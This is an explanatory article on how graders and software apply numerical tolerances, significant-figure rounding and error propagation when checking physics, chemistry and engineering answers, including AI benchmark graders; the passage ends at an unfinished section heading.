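# Numerical tolerance and significant-figure rules in checking scientific answers

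## Why scientific answers are graded with a tolerance

When graders check numerical answers in physics, chemistry and engineering, they compare each submitted answer with a reference answer. The tolerance is the largest difference allowed between the two. The grader may be a teacher, an examiner or software. The two main kinds of software grader are rule-based graders, which compare answers by fixed, written rules, and model judges, which are language models instructed to decide whether an answer matches the reference. Researchers use both to score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test problems.

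Graders need a tolerance because two people who solve a problem correctly will often get different numbers. One may keep more digits or take a constant from a different table. A grader who required identical digits would wrongly fail one of them. But wrong answers can also be close to the reference, so a grader who allows some difference will sometimes accept one.

### A worked example

A hoist lifts a 2.50 kg mass through 12.0 m. The energy the mass gains is its mass times the gravitational acceleration g times the height. With g = 9.81 m/s²:

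E = 2.50 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 12.0 m = 294.3 J

Suppose the reference answer is 294.3 J and four students submit 294 J, 290 J, 300 J and 306 J. The student with 294 J did the calculation above and rounded to three significant figures. (Significant figures are the digits of a written number that carry information about its value; 2.50 and 12.0 have three each.) The student with 290 J rounded to two. The student with 300 J took g as 10 m/s², as many people do for quick calculations. The student with 306 J copied the mass as 2.60 kg but did everything else correctly.

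A tolerance can be absolute or relative. An absolute tolerance, such as ±3 J, is in the units of the answer and stays the same however large the answer is. A relative tolerance is a fraction or percentage of the reference answer. Here a 1% tolerance is 2.9 J, so any answer from about 291.4 to 297.2 J passes. The results for the four answers at four relative tolerances are as follows.

| Answer | Cause of the difference | Size of the difference | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
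|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 J | rounded to three figures | 0.1% low | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 290 J | rounded to two figures | 1.5% low | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 300 J | g taken as 10 m/s² | 1.9% high | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 306 J | mass miscopied as 2.60 kg | 4.0% high | fail | fail | fail | pass |

A 2% tolerance passes the three students who understood the problem and copied it correctly, and fails the one who slipped, but only by luck. If the fourth student had miscopied the mass as 2.55 kg instead, the result to three figures would have been 300 J, the same answer as the student who used g = 10 m/s². A student who first works out the weight (24.525 N), rounds it to 25 N and then multiplies by 12.0 m also gets 300 J. A tolerance depends only on the size of the difference from the correct answer, so any tolerance must pass all three of these students or fail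 all three.

### Where the differences come from

Final rounding is the most harmless source of differences between correct answers. It is also the easiest to allow for, because a grader who asks for three significant figures knows that rounding changes a correct result by at most 0.5%.

Intermediate rounding is harder to predict, because it depends on which steps a solver writes down and how many digits the solver keeps at each one. Rounding the weight to 24.5 N gives a final answer of 294 J, while rounding it to 25 N gives 300 J. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of the calculations that medical physicists do by hand, includes problems about the radiation dose at a point near a radioactive source. Solvers have to compute several distances first, and rounding those distances changed the dose by as much as 1.0%, so Nusrat widened the planned tolerance for these problems from 1% to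 2%.

Competent solvers may also differ on constants and other conventions, which are choices the problem leaves open. The standard example is the value of g. College Board's *Advanced Placement Physics Mechanics Table of Information* (2024), the official sheet for a major American school physics examination, gives 9.8 m/s², which makes the energy exactly 294 J. A student who uses that value therefore gives the same answer as one who uses 9.81 and rounds to three figures, but for a different reason.

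Other conventions affect answers far more than the third digit of g. Some of Nusrat's problems ask how thick a wall must be to shield a radiotherapy room, but don't say what fraction of the treatment load to count in the wall's direction. The reference answers count all of it, while the worked examples in the governing report count a quarter in one common geometry, which makes the wall 4.8 to 27.9% thinner. Nine answers from AI models followed those examples and were marked wrong. A tolerance wide enough to accept all such answers would accept almost anything, so it is better to state the convention in the question, as Nusrat plans to do in the next version.

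Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, attribute cases like this to a flaw in the question. Their team of physicists re-examined answers that six physics benchmarks had scored as wrong. They faulted the benchmark whenever the question left out an assumption that was needed to fix the intended answer and that a reader could not infer unambiguously. It's not obvious how the lifted-mass problem would fare under that test if it omitted g, because the three-figure data suggest a three-figure value for g but don't confirm it.

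Tabulated data cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. The density of water is 998.2 kg/m³ at 20 °C and 997.0 kg/m³ at 25 °C, so two solvers who look up "the density of water" may start with values 0.1% apart. Even fundamental constants change slightly between editions of the official tables. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) checks values of physical constants against the 2022 edition of the internationally recommended set. It accepts a value for a measured constant if it differs from the 2022 value by no more than the published uncertainty or the change since the 2018 edition, whichever is larger. These changes are at most four parts in a billion, but without the allowance a solver could fail for using an older table.

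Two sound methods can also give different answers. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests AI agents on the analysis of biological data, and one task is to count the cells that remain after filtering out poor measurements. The reference answer is 1,374,915 cells, with an absolute tolerance of 50 cells because analysts who apply reasonable filters in a different order get slightly different counts. However, the difference between another valid method and a mistake is not always clear. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe problems in which the diameter of an airborne particle depends on a correction factor that itself depends on the diameter. The solver has to repeat the calculation until the value settles. Language models working without code often stopped after one round, which gives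 an approximation. Whether that approximation passes depends on how fast the values settle and how wide the tolerance is.

Real mistakes can be of any size. A student who misreads the height as 12.1 m gets 296.8 J, which is only 0.8% high and passes at a 1% tolerance. Mistakes can also cancel. A mass of 2.60 kg and a height of 11.5 m are both wrong, but together they give 293.3 J, which passes even at 0.5%. Nusrat found this in practice, with two errors in the answers of one model, GPT-6 Luna, that offset each other within the tolerance.

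Some graders try other ways to identify the cause of a wrong answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares each wrong answer with the values that known shortcuts would produce, and labels it a "trap" if it matches one shortcut on at least 70% of the quantities where that shortcut's value differs from the reference. It labels a wrong answer a "near-miss" if every quantity is within 5% of the reference. These labels are more informative than a bare fail, but they are still inferred from the number, and the three routes to 300 J show how such an inference can go wrong.

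### False rejection and false acceptance

A grader can make a false rejection, marking a correct answer wrong, or a false acceptance, marking a wrong answer correct. If g = 10 m/s² is a legitimate choice, the 1% tolerance in the table falsely rejects 300 J. The 5% tolerance falsely accepts 306 J.

Some false rejections come from notation rather than tolerance. Ansari and colleagues show a rule-based grader giving no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grader compared their form, so a looser numerical tolerance would not have helped.

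Widening a tolerance can reduce false rejections, but it can also increase false acceptances. If the tolerance goes from 1% to 2%, the only results that change are for answers between 1% and 2% away from the reference, which now pass instead of failing. The correct answers among them are no longer falsely rejected, but the wrong ones are now falsely accepted. Widening therefore never adds a false rejection or removes a false acceptance, and the reverse is true of narrowing.

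Factory inspectors have long faced this trade-off. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), uses the same two terms for the inspector's errors. In one of its examples, a machine makes resistors whose resistance must be within 0.2 Ω of 1,500 Ω, and about 90 in every 100 meet that requirement. The inspector's meter is slightly inexact, so to keep bad resistors from reaching customers, the inspector accepts only readings within 0.18 Ω of 1,500 Ω. On average, this rejects 7 of the 90 good resistors and accepts about 1 of the 10 bad ones. Stricter limits would reject more bad resistors but also more good ones.

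The comparison with grading is useful but imperfect. The inspector's meter does not show the true resistance, whereas a grader reads the submitted number exactly but cannot see how the solver got it. A better meter would help the inspector reduce both errors, and reading the working would do the same for the grader.

How often a grader accepts wrong answers depends on how far the mistakes move the answer compared with the tolerance, and Nusrat measured this. The study lists 97 mistakes that a physicist could make and applies each one at every difficulty level where it is possible, which gives 180 combinations. For each combination, Nusrat computed the wrong answer on 500 sets of inputs and counted how often a grader who sees only the final number would reject it. The tolerances ran from 0.5% to 2%. The grader would reject 71 to 100% of the answers when a mistake typically moved the answer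 by at least twice the tolerance, but at most 48% when it typically moved the answer by less than the tolerance. Leaving out either of two small correction factors in the calibration of a treatment beam never led to a rejection, even though the official procedure requires both and the tolerance there was the tightest in the study. The study did not measure how often anyone makes these mistakes.

The choice between an absolute and a relative tolerance also matters. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer-checking programs, tested them with whole-number answers that were off by one. One program, which used a relative tolerance of 0.01%, rejected every such answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one at 10,000 or above, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by exactly 0.01%. An error that small would be acceptable for an energy in joules, but a count that is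 off by one is wrong. A relative tolerance also fails when the reference answer is zero, since any percentage of zero is zero and no error is allowed. *PhysMent* (2026), a benchmark of simulated physics scenes, allows 5% but adds a small absolute allowance for cases such as the net force on a body at rest, where the reference answer is 0 N.

### When the tolerance decides, and where it comes from

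This trade-off matters little when correct and incorrect answers are far apart. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write physics simulations, correct programs differed by no more than about 0.6 of the tolerance, while programs with a single planted bug had a median error of roughly 1,600 times the tolerance. Because the typical incorrect program was so far outside the tolerance, making it somewhat wider or narrower would change few results. The OIML guide makes the same point about factories, where a process that rarely produces items near the limits leads to few wrong decisions.

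The lifted mass is at the opposite extreme, where acceptable and unacceptable answers have the same numerical value. Most sets of scientific problems presumably fall between the two extremes. For any test, it is therefore an empirical question whether the choice of tolerance affects who passes, or whether the answers are so clearly right or wrong that any reasonable tolerance gives the same result.

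A tolerance may follow from the task itself, or the grader may have to choose it. Nusrat found that none of the documents governing the medical calculations sets a tolerance for grading a hand calculation against an exact answer, and so derived one from how far small changes in the inputs move the result. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* similarly allows at least 1%, and more when a 1% change in one input causes a large percentage change in the answer. Both procedures tie the tolerance to the problem. The OIML guide instead treats the choice of limits as one of "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of getting it wrong.

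The two approaches give different results for the lifted mass. Each input has a sensitivity of 1, so the engineering rule gives a tolerance of 1%, and 300 J fails. But a teacher who told the class to use g = 10 m/s² would have good reason to accept that answer.

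## How a grader compares two numbers

A grader who sets a tolerance of 1% must also choose a formula for applying it, because there are several and they can give different results. In the formulas below, x is the submitted answer and r is the reference answer. Vertical bars mean the size of a number without its sign, so |x − r| is the gap between the two answers.

### Absolute and relative tests

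An absolute test passes an answer if

|x − r| ≤ a

where a is the absolute tolerance. WeBWorK's *Numerical Tolerance*, a sample question for the WeBWorK homework system, has a reference answer of 1.5708 and an absolute tolerance of 0.0001, so answers from 1.5707 to 1.5709 pass. Absolute tests also suit counts. Workman, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *scBench*, test AI agents on the analysis of gene activity in single cells, and one question asks how many clusters a set of blood cells falls into. The reference answer is 12 and the tolerance is 2, because different clustering methods and settings give somewhat different counts.

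An absolute tolerance that suits one answer may be useless for another. In the lifted-mass problem, a tolerance of 3 J is about 1% of the 294.3 J reference. If the hoist lifted the same mass by 12 cm instead of 12 m, the energy would be 2.943 J, and the same tolerance would accept an answer of zero.

A relative test avoids this by scaling the tolerance to the reference answer:

|x − r| ≤ τ|r|

Here τ is the tolerance as a fraction, such as 0.01 for 1%. STACK, an online system for grading mathematics and science questions, uses a default τ of 0.05. STACK's *NumRelative*, a published list of the system's grading results, shows 0.95 and 1.05 passing against a reference of 1, and 0.949 failing. Multiplying or dividing all the numbers by 10³³ doesn't change the results.

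The absolute value bars around r matter when the reference is negative. Without them, if r is −20 J and τ is 1%, the tolerance is −0.2 J, and no answer can pass because the size of a difference is never negative. Moodle is another course platform, and its *Question Engine 2* reproduces code in which the programmers commented that the upper and lower limits would swap places without the absolute value.

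A relative test allows no error when the reference is zero. Some graders write the test as |x − r|/|r| ≤ τ, as Workman and colleagues do, and a zero reference then causes division by zero. References close to zero also cause trouble, especially if they come from subtracting two similar numbers. Suppose forces of 50.00 N and 49.94 N pull in opposite directions, so the net force is 0.06 N. A student who rounds the smaller force to 49.9 N gets 0.10 N, which is 67% too high, although the rounding changed that force by less than 0.1%.

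The choice between ≤ and < in the formula can affect whether an answer exactly at the limit passes. STACK's documentation, *Numerical answer tests*, specifies ≤ for the relative test and < for the absolute test, so such an answer is meant to pass the relative test and fail the absolute one.

### Which number to divide by

The numbers 100 and 105 differ by 5, which is 5.0% of 100 but 4.8% of 105. In *PEP 485*, the design document for a Python comparison function, Barker (2015) considers scaling the tolerance to a chosen one of the two numbers, to the larger, to the smaller, or to their average. The table shows which answers pass against a reference of 100 under each choice, and also when the tolerance is scaled to the submitted answer.

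| Tolerance is a percentage of | Accepted at 5% | Accepted at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| the reference answer | 95.00 to 105.00 | 50.0 to 150.0 |
| the larger number | 95.00 to 105.26 | 50.0 to 200.0 |
| the smaller number | 95.24 to 105.00 | 66.7 to 150.0 |
| the average | 95.12 to 105.13 | 60.0 to 166.7 |
| the submitted answer | 95.24 to 105.26 | 66.7 to 200.0 |

At small tolerances, it makes little difference which number the tolerance is scaled to, as Barker shows. Let A be the larger number, B the smaller and τ the relative tolerance. Scaling to A allows a difference of τA and scaling to B allows τB, so the two allowances differ by τ(A − B). Since A − B can be no more than τA for a pair that passes when scaled to A, the allowances for that pair differ by at most τ²A. At a 10% tolerance, 10 and 9 pass when scaled to 10, which allows a difference of 1.0, but fail when scaled to 9, which allows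 only 0.9. At 2%, the allowances differ by at most 0.04% of A, so few grading decisions would depend on the choice.

Barker recommends dividing the difference by the known value to check whether a computed value is within some percentage of it. Grading does this kind of check, so the reference answer is the natural denominator. Python's function uses the larger number instead, because Barker wanted a general-purpose test that gives the same result whichever number comes first.

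Moodle also offers a "geometric" tolerance, which accepts answers from r/(1 + τ) to r(1 + τ). For positive numbers, this is the same as dividing the difference by the smaller number and checking that the result is at most τ. It works well for rough estimates. At τ = 100% it accepts anything from half the reference to double it, whereas an ordinary relative test accepts anything from zero to double.

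### Combining absolute and relative tolerances

Since a relative test fails at zero and an absolute test fails when answers vary widely in size, many graders combine them. One way is to add the two allowances:

|x − r| ≤ a + τ|r|

Another is to use the larger one:

|x − r| ≤ max(a, τ|r|)

A rule of "whichever is more lenient" is the same as taking the maximum, since an answer passes if it satisfies either test.

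With a reference of 10, an absolute tolerance of 0.5 and a relative tolerance of 5%, each allowance is 0.5, so the maximum accepts 9.5 to 10.5 and the sum accepts 9 to 11. An answer of 10.8 passes only under the sum. Barker criticises the sum because, when the two allowances are similar, it permits about twice the difference that the user probably expected. The sum never permits more than twice as much as the maximum, and the two rules nearly agree when one allowance is much larger than the other.

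The bigger risk in both rules is that the absolute term dominates when the reference value is small. Under the maximum rule, this happens whenever |r| is below a/τ.

### A worked case: ThermoQA

Düzkar (2026), in *THERMOQA*, a benchmark of 293 thermodynamics problems for language models, allows ±2% or ±0.5, whichever is more lenient. The absolute part therefore takes over for references below 0.5/0.02 = 25. One of the example questions asks for several properties of water at 402 °C and about 250 times atmospheric pressure. Applied as written, the rule gives these results:

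| Property | Reference answer | Allowed difference | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthalpy (kJ/kg) | 2,585.77 | 51.7 (2%) | 2,534.1 to 2,637.5 |
| Density (kg/m³) | 166.84 | 3.34 (2%) | 163.5 to 170.2 |
| Entropy (kJ/(kg·K)) | 5.1479 | 0.5 (9.7%) | 4.65 to 5.65 |
| Specific volume (m³/kg) | 0.005994 | 0.5 (about 8,300%) | −0.494 to 0.506 |

Specific volume is the space one kilogram takes up, or 1 divided by the density. The last row therefore tests the same knowledge as the density row, but the rule is strict about density and accepts almost any specific volume. An answer of 0.5 m³/kg would pass, even though it implies a density of 2 kg/m³ instead of 167.

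An absolute tolerance of ±0.5 can be too loose for dimensionless quantities, such as the efficiency of a power plant. If the reference efficiency is 0.35, this tolerance accepts anything from −0.15 to 0.85. Düzkar found that the rule passed values with errors above 20% on quantities between 0 and 1, and so set the absolute tolerance for dimensionless quantities to ±0.02.

That is much better for an efficiency of 0.35, where the accepted range becomes 0.33 to 0.37. It is still 5.7% of the reference either way, almost three times the 2% in the main rule, and the percentage grows as the efficiency falls. Consider an ideal heat engine that runs between warm water at 25 °C and cold water at 5 °C. Its efficiency is 1 minus the ratio of the absolute temperatures:

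1 − 278.15/298.15 = 0.067

For a correct efficiency of 0.067, a tolerance of ±0.02 accepts answers from 0.047 to 0.087, or about 30% either way. A student who misreads the cold temperature as 10 °C gets 0.050, which is 25% too low, and passes. If the correct efficiency were 0.02, an answer of zero would pass.

A smaller absolute tolerance would fix this. Rounding an efficiency to three decimal places changes it by at most 0.0005, so a rule of ±2% or ±0.0005, whichever is larger, would allow for that rounding and apply the 2% to every efficiency above 0.025.

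### Accepted ranges

Instead of stating a tolerance, a grader can give the lowest and highest answers that pass:

L ≤ x ≤ U

Unlike a single tolerance, the range doesn't have to be centred on the reference answer, and it can be open at one end. In one of Workman and colleagues' questions, an agent must work out how much a treatment changes a gene's activity. The reference is −1.25 on a logarithmic scale, and any answer of −1.1 or lower passes. This checks that the agent found a large enough fall in activity, but an absurd answer of −50 would also pass.

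When a problem has two legitimate answers, a range that covers both can also accept wrong answers between them. For the lifted mass, a range of 293 to 301 J accepts 294 J and the 300 J that comes from taking g as 10 m/s², but also the 296.8 J of the student who misread the height as 12.1 m. It would be better to list 294.3 J and 300 J as separate reference answers, each with a tolerance of 0.5%. The 296.8 J answer would then fail, though a student who reached 300 J through a mistake would still pass.

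### Rounding before comparing

A grader who asks for three significant figures may round both numbers to three figures and pass the answer if they match. This can separate numbers that are almost equal. For example, 2.3449 rounds to 2.34 and 2.3451 rounds to 2.35, so they don't match even though they differ by less than 0.01%. But 2.3451 and 2.3549 both round to 2.35, so they match despite being almost 50 times further apart.

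STACK's significant-figures test rounds the teacher's answer before comparing it with the student's, and its verdicts show the same problem. *NumSigFigs*, the list of verdicts for that test, includes a teacher's answer of 0.04985 graded to three figures. A student who enters 0.0499 passes and one who enters 0.0498 fails, although both are exactly 0.00005 away. The test rounds a final 5 up. Some scientists instead round a final 5 to the nearest even digit, which gives 0.0498, so a student who correctly followed that convention would fail.

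STACK lets teachers relax the test by asking for an answer written to four figures but accurate to only three. For a reference of 3.1415927, the strict four-figure test accepts 3.142 and rejects 3.143, while the relaxed version accepts both. This tolerates a wrong last digit but moves the problem at the rounding boundary one digit earlier.

Matching decimal places is similar, but the grader counts digits after the decimal point. It behaves roughly like an absolute test, so it is also too loose for small values and too strict for large ones. To two decimal places, the specific volume of 0.005994 m³/kg in the ThermoQA example rounds to 0.01, and so does 0.0149, which is about two and a half times as large. For the enthalpy of 2,585.77 kJ/kg, matching two decimal places would require six correct figures. STACK's version also checks formatting by requiring trailing zeros, so a student must write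 12.30 rather than 12.3, even though the values are equal.

The boundary problem goes away if the grader subtracts before rounding. Barker describes an older Python testing function that rounds the difference between two numbers to a set number of decimal places and checks whether the result is zero, which is another form of absolute test. The difference between 2.3449 and 2.3451 is 0.0002, which rounds to 0.00 at two decimal places, so the two numbers match.

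### Converting significant figures into percentages

No single percentage is equivalent to "three significant figures". Any positive number can be written as m × 10ᵏ, where m is at least 1 and less than 10. Rounding to n significant figures changes m by at most half a unit in the last figure, so the relative change is at most about

0.5 × 10¹⁻ⁿ / m

For three figures this is 0.005/m. It is largest when the number begins with 1.00 and ten times smaller when it begins with 9.99.

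| Number begins with | Two figures | Three figures | Four figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2.94 | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.017% |
| 5.00 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 9.99 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

A grader who wants to accept every answer correctly rounded to three figures has to allow an error of about 0.5%. This tolerance is much looser for some references than for others. For a reference of 1.20, it accepts only one three-figure answer, 1.20, but for a reference of 9.50 it accepts nine, from 9.46 to 9.54. A tolerance of 0.05% would suit numbers just below 10, but it would reject an answer of 1.00 correctly rounded from 1.004.

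Rounding the reference answer as well as the submitted one can double the tolerance a grader needs. Suppose two sound calculations give 1.0049 and 1.0051. Rounded to three figures, they become 1.00 and 1.01, which are 1% apart. A grader with a reference of 1.00 would need a 1% tolerance to accept 1.01, but only about 0.5% if the reference had been left at 1.0049.

### Defaults in Python and NumPy

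People who write grading programs often use a ready-made comparison function. Two common ones are isclose in Python's built-in math module and a function of the same name in NumPy, a widely used package for numerical work. Python's *math* documentation gives the first formula as

|x − r| ≤ max(τ × max(|x|, |r|), a)

and NumPy gives the second as

|x − r| ≤ a + τ|r|

| | Python's math.isclose | NumPy's isclose |
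|---|---|---|
| Default relative tolerance τ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Default absolute tolerance a | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| How the two combine | the larger one | the sum |
| Relative part scales with | the larger number | the number entered second |

With NumPy, the order of the two numbers matters. If τ is 4.8% and a is 0, entering 105 and then 100 gives a fail, because 5 is more than 4.8% of 100. Entering 100 and then 105 gives a pass. A grader should therefore enter the reference second.

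These defaults deal with floating-point error, which arises because computers store most numbers to only about 16 significant digits, in binary. Many ordinary decimals have no exact binary form, so a computer that subtracts 1 from 1.05 gets slightly more than 0.05. An answer of 1.05 would then wrongly fail a strict check that it is within 0.05 of 1. Moodle's code adds a margin of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the tolerance to prevent this. Barker chose 10⁻⁹ for Python because it is about half the available digits, and a good numerical method shouldn't lose more than that.

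A student who rounds 294.3 J to 294 J is 0.1% low. That error is about 100 times the default relative tolerance of NumPy's `isclose` and a million times that of Python's `math.isclose`, so both functions would reject the answer.

NumPy's default absolute tolerance causes the opposite problem for very small numbers. NumPy's documentation warns that 1 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ count as close. The radius of a hydrogen atom in metres is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so an answer 100 times too large would pass with the default settings.

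Barker set Python's absolute default to zero to avoid such cases. The drawback is that any nonzero answer fails against a reference of zero until the user sets an absolute tolerance. Barker preferred this because a failed test prompts the user to choose a suitable value, while a test that wrongly passes may go unnoticed.

Even the small margin allowed for floating-point error can cause this problem. In 2012, Moodle's developers discussed a bug in version 2.0, where the margin for absolute tolerances never fell below 10⁻¹⁴, however small the reference. With a reference of 10⁻²⁰ and a tolerance of zero, the program accepted answers up to a million times too large.

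## Significant-figure rules compared with error propagation

Students usually learn a short set of rules for how many significant figures to keep in an answer. These rules matter to graders because many students use them to round correct answers, and some coursework platforms penalise students who don't. Error propagation works out more carefully how precisely the inputs determine an answer. The results of the two methods sometimes differ by more than a typical tolerance.

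### The classroom rules

*Standard Practice for Using Significant Digits in Test Data to Determine Conformance* (2022), from the standards body ASTM, gives rules for counting significant figures. Leading zeros don't count, so 0.0034 has two significant figures. Zeros at the end count if the number has a decimal point, so 32.00 has four. Without a decimal point, zeros at the end are ambiguous, so 140,000 Pa may have anything from two to six. Writing it as 1.40 × 10⁵ Pa shows that it has three. Exact numbers, such as the 2 in "the diameter is twice the radius", have unlimited significant figures.

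Different operations have different rules for rounding the result. ASTM's 1990 edition of the same document includes all four of these:

| Operation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Stop at the last column where every number has a significant digit | 11.24 + 9.3 + 6.32 = 26.86, written 26.9 |
| Multiplication and division | Keep as many figures as the input with the fewest | 2.50 × 9.81 × 12.0 = 294.3, written 294 |
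| Logarithms | Keep as many decimal places as the input has figures | ln 3.46 = 1.2413, written 1.241 |
| Powers of 10 or e | Keep as many figures as the exponent has decimal places | 10³·⁴⁶ = 2,884, written 2,900 |

Jargowsky (2014) explains the addition rule with the sum 12.36 + 4.6 + 0.789 = 17.749. The 4.6 could stand for anything from 4.55 to 4.65, so its hundredths digit is unknown. That makes the hundredths digit of the sum unknown too, so the answer is rounded to 17.7. The answer has three figures although 4.6 has two, because the addition rule depends on columns, not the number of figures.

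The logarithm rule has a similar basis. Raising x by 1% adds about 0.01 to ln x, however large x is. The number of significant figures in x roughly describes its percentage precision, so it determines the number of decimal places to keep in the logarithm.

A calculation may need more than one significant-figure rule. ASTM's 1990 edition gives the example (926 − 923.4)/4.3. The subtraction gives 2.6, but 926 has no tenths digit, so only one figure of the difference is significant. The final answer is therefore 0.6.

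### What the last digit is supposed to mean

All these rules assume that the last written digit marks where the uncertainty begins. Under ASTM's 1990 edition, people reading an instrument should record every digit they know exactly and one they estimate. If the liquid in a burette marked every 0.1 mL stands about six tenths of the way from 9.7 to 9.8, the reading is 9.76 mL.

The rules don't specify how uncertain that last digit is. Chem1's *Significant figures and rounding off*, an online chemistry lesson, interprets 3.3 g as 3.3 ± 0.05 g, or half a unit in the last place. That limit is right for a number rounded from a more exact one. An estimated digit is less certain, since two people reading the same burette could easily write 9.76 and 9.77.

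Denker and Smith (2018), in *Guard Digits versus Roundoff Error versus Overall Uncertainty*, count anything between 0.15 and 1.5 units in the last digit as "comparable" to half a unit, so by their definition the last digit gives the uncertainty only to within a factor of ten. ASTM's 2022 edition warns readers not to infer a measurement's precision from its number of digits at all.

In a textbook exercise, however, the digits are often the only information about precision. A solver who wants an uncertainty for a mass of 2.50 kg has to assume something like ±0.005 kg. Error propagation still depends on this assumption, but it correctly calculates its effect on the answer.

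### Error propagation

Suppose an answer y depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and each input could be wrong by up to Δx₁, Δx₂ and so on. The largest resulting error in y is approximately

Δy = |∂y/∂x₁| Δx₁ + |∂y/∂x₂| Δx₂ + …

The term ∂y/∂x₁ is the change in y for each unit of change in x₁ when the other inputs stay fixed. This worst-case formula assumes that every input is wrong by the full amount and that all the errors push y in the same direction.

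If the errors are independent, they will often partly cancel. Scientists therefore usually describe each input by its standard uncertainty u, which is a standard deviation, and combine them as the square root of a sum of squares:

u(y) = √[(∂y/∂x₁)² u(x₁)² + (∂y/∂x₂)² u(x₂)² + …]

The sensitivity of an answer to an input is the percentage change in the answer caused by a 1% change in that input:

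S₁ = (x₁/y) × ∂y/∂x₁

Multiplying each input's percentage error by the absolute value of its sensitivity and adding the products gives the worst-case percentage error. Squaring the products before adding them, then taking the square root of the sum, gives the root-sum-square percentage error.

When a formula only multiplies, divides and raises to powers, the sensitivity to each input is its exponent. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so the sensitivity is 1 for mass and 2 for speed. If mass and speed are each uncertain by 1%, the worst-case error is 1% + 2% = 3%, and the root-sum-of-squares figure is √(1² + 2²) = 2.2%.

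Subtraction can make a sensitivity very large. In 926 − 923.4 = 2.6, the sensitivity to the first number is 926/2.6, or about 356. Changing 926 by half a unit, or about 0.05%, changes the difference by about 19%.

The root-sum-of-squares formula is wrong when the errors have a common cause. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008) gives the example of ten 1,000 Ω resistors connected end to end, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 Ω. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 10 × 0.1 = 1 Ω. The root-sum-of-squares formula, which treats the errors as independent, would give 0.32 Ω.

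Both formulas also assume that y changes linearly over the range of each input's uncertainty. JCGM recommends extra terms when the curvature is significant. It also describes a numerical method that avoids calculus by recalculating y with one input raised and then lowered by its standard uncertainty, and taking half the difference between the two results. Nusrat changed the inputs in a similar way to set the tolerances in *MedPhysBench*.

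### What the measurement guide recommends instead of counting digits

JCGM's guide is usually called the GUM, and JCGM (2023) still lists the 2008 text as one of the GUM's parts. The method is to estimate a standard uncertainty for each input, combine these with the root-sum-of-squares formula (or its version for correlated errors), and state the result with its uncertainty. The input uncertainties may come from repeated measurements or other information, such as a calibration certificate. If a temperature is known only to lie between 96 and 104 °C, the GUM treats every value in the range as equally likely. The standard uncertainty is then half the width of the range divided by √3, or 2.3 °C.

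The number of digits matters much less in error propagation than under significant-figure rules. Transmille's *ProCal Uncertainty Rounding Rules* (2023), a support page for calibration software, quotes the GUM's advice that two significant figures are usually enough for the uncertainty, though later calculations may need more.

In one of JCGM's examples, 20 temperature readings have a mean of 100.14 °C with a standard uncertainty of 0.33 °C. Significant figures can't express that uncertainty well. Writing 100.1 °C implies an uncertainty of about 0.05 °C, which is too small, while writing 100 °C to three figures implies 0.5 °C and drops part of the measured value.

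ASTM's 1990 edition also bases rounding on the standard deviation. The rounding unit should be between 0.05 and 0.5 times the standard deviation. Rounding within this range increases the standard deviation by at most about 1%. For a result of 1.45729 with a standard deviation of 0.0052, a unit of 0.001 fits, which gives 1.457. ASTM allows the digit-counting rules when there is no estimate of the standard deviation.

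The best argument for teaching significant-figure rules is probably that they need no calculus or extra data and stop students from copying ten digits off a calculator. But rules that serve as a fallback for reporting measurements aren't necessarily a good standard for grading answers.

### When following the rule fails a 3% tolerance

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a rectangle 9.8 m long and 1.28 m wide:

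9.8 × 1.28 = 12.544 m²

The length has two significant figures, so the multiplication rule gives 13 m².

For error propagation, take each input as uncertain by half a unit in its last place. The length is 9.8 ± 0.05 m, or 0.51%, and the width is 1.28 ± 0.005 m, or 0.39%. Both sensitivities are 1, so the worst-case error is 0.51% + 0.39% = 0.90%, or 0.113 m². Multiplying the smallest possible values and then the largest confirms this:

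9.75 × 1.275 = 12.43 m²
9.85 × 1.285 = 12.66 m²

The multiplication rule's answer of 13 m² is outside the range that the inputs allow. The GUM's method divides each half-unit by √3 to get a standard uncertainty. The combined standard uncertainty is then 0.37%, or 0.047 m², so 13 m² is almost ten standard uncertainties above 12.544 m². ASTM's method based on the standard deviation would give 12.54 m², which has two more figures than the multiplication rule allows.

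If the reference answer is 12.544 m², these are the results at a 3% tolerance:

| Answer | How the student got it | Difference | Result at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.544 | copied every digit | none | pass |
| 12.5 | rounded to three figures, against the rule | 0.4% low | pass |
| 13 | followed the multiplication rule | 3.6% high | fail |
| 12.936 | misread the width as 1.32 m | 3.1% high | fail |

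Of the four answers, the one from the student who followed the rule is furthest from the reference, so any tolerance wide enough to accept 13 also accepts the misread width. Changing the reference answer to 13 doesn't help, because 12.544 is 3.5% below 13 and now fails. The grader could list 12.544 and 13 as separate reference answers, as with the two values of g.

The conflict arises because multiplying by 1.28 moves the answer from below 10 to above it, where rounding to two significant figures is much coarser. Half a unit in the last place is 0.5% of 9.8 but 3.8% of 13.

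The rule can also make an answer look too precise. It rounds 1.1 × 8.9 = 9.79 to 9.8, which suggests an uncertainty of ±0.05. The inputs allow anything from 9.29 to 10.29, a range about ten times wider. This does no harm when a grader compares 9.8 with 9.79, but it would mislead someone who inferred the uncertainty from the number of digits.

### How often the multiplication rule loses precision

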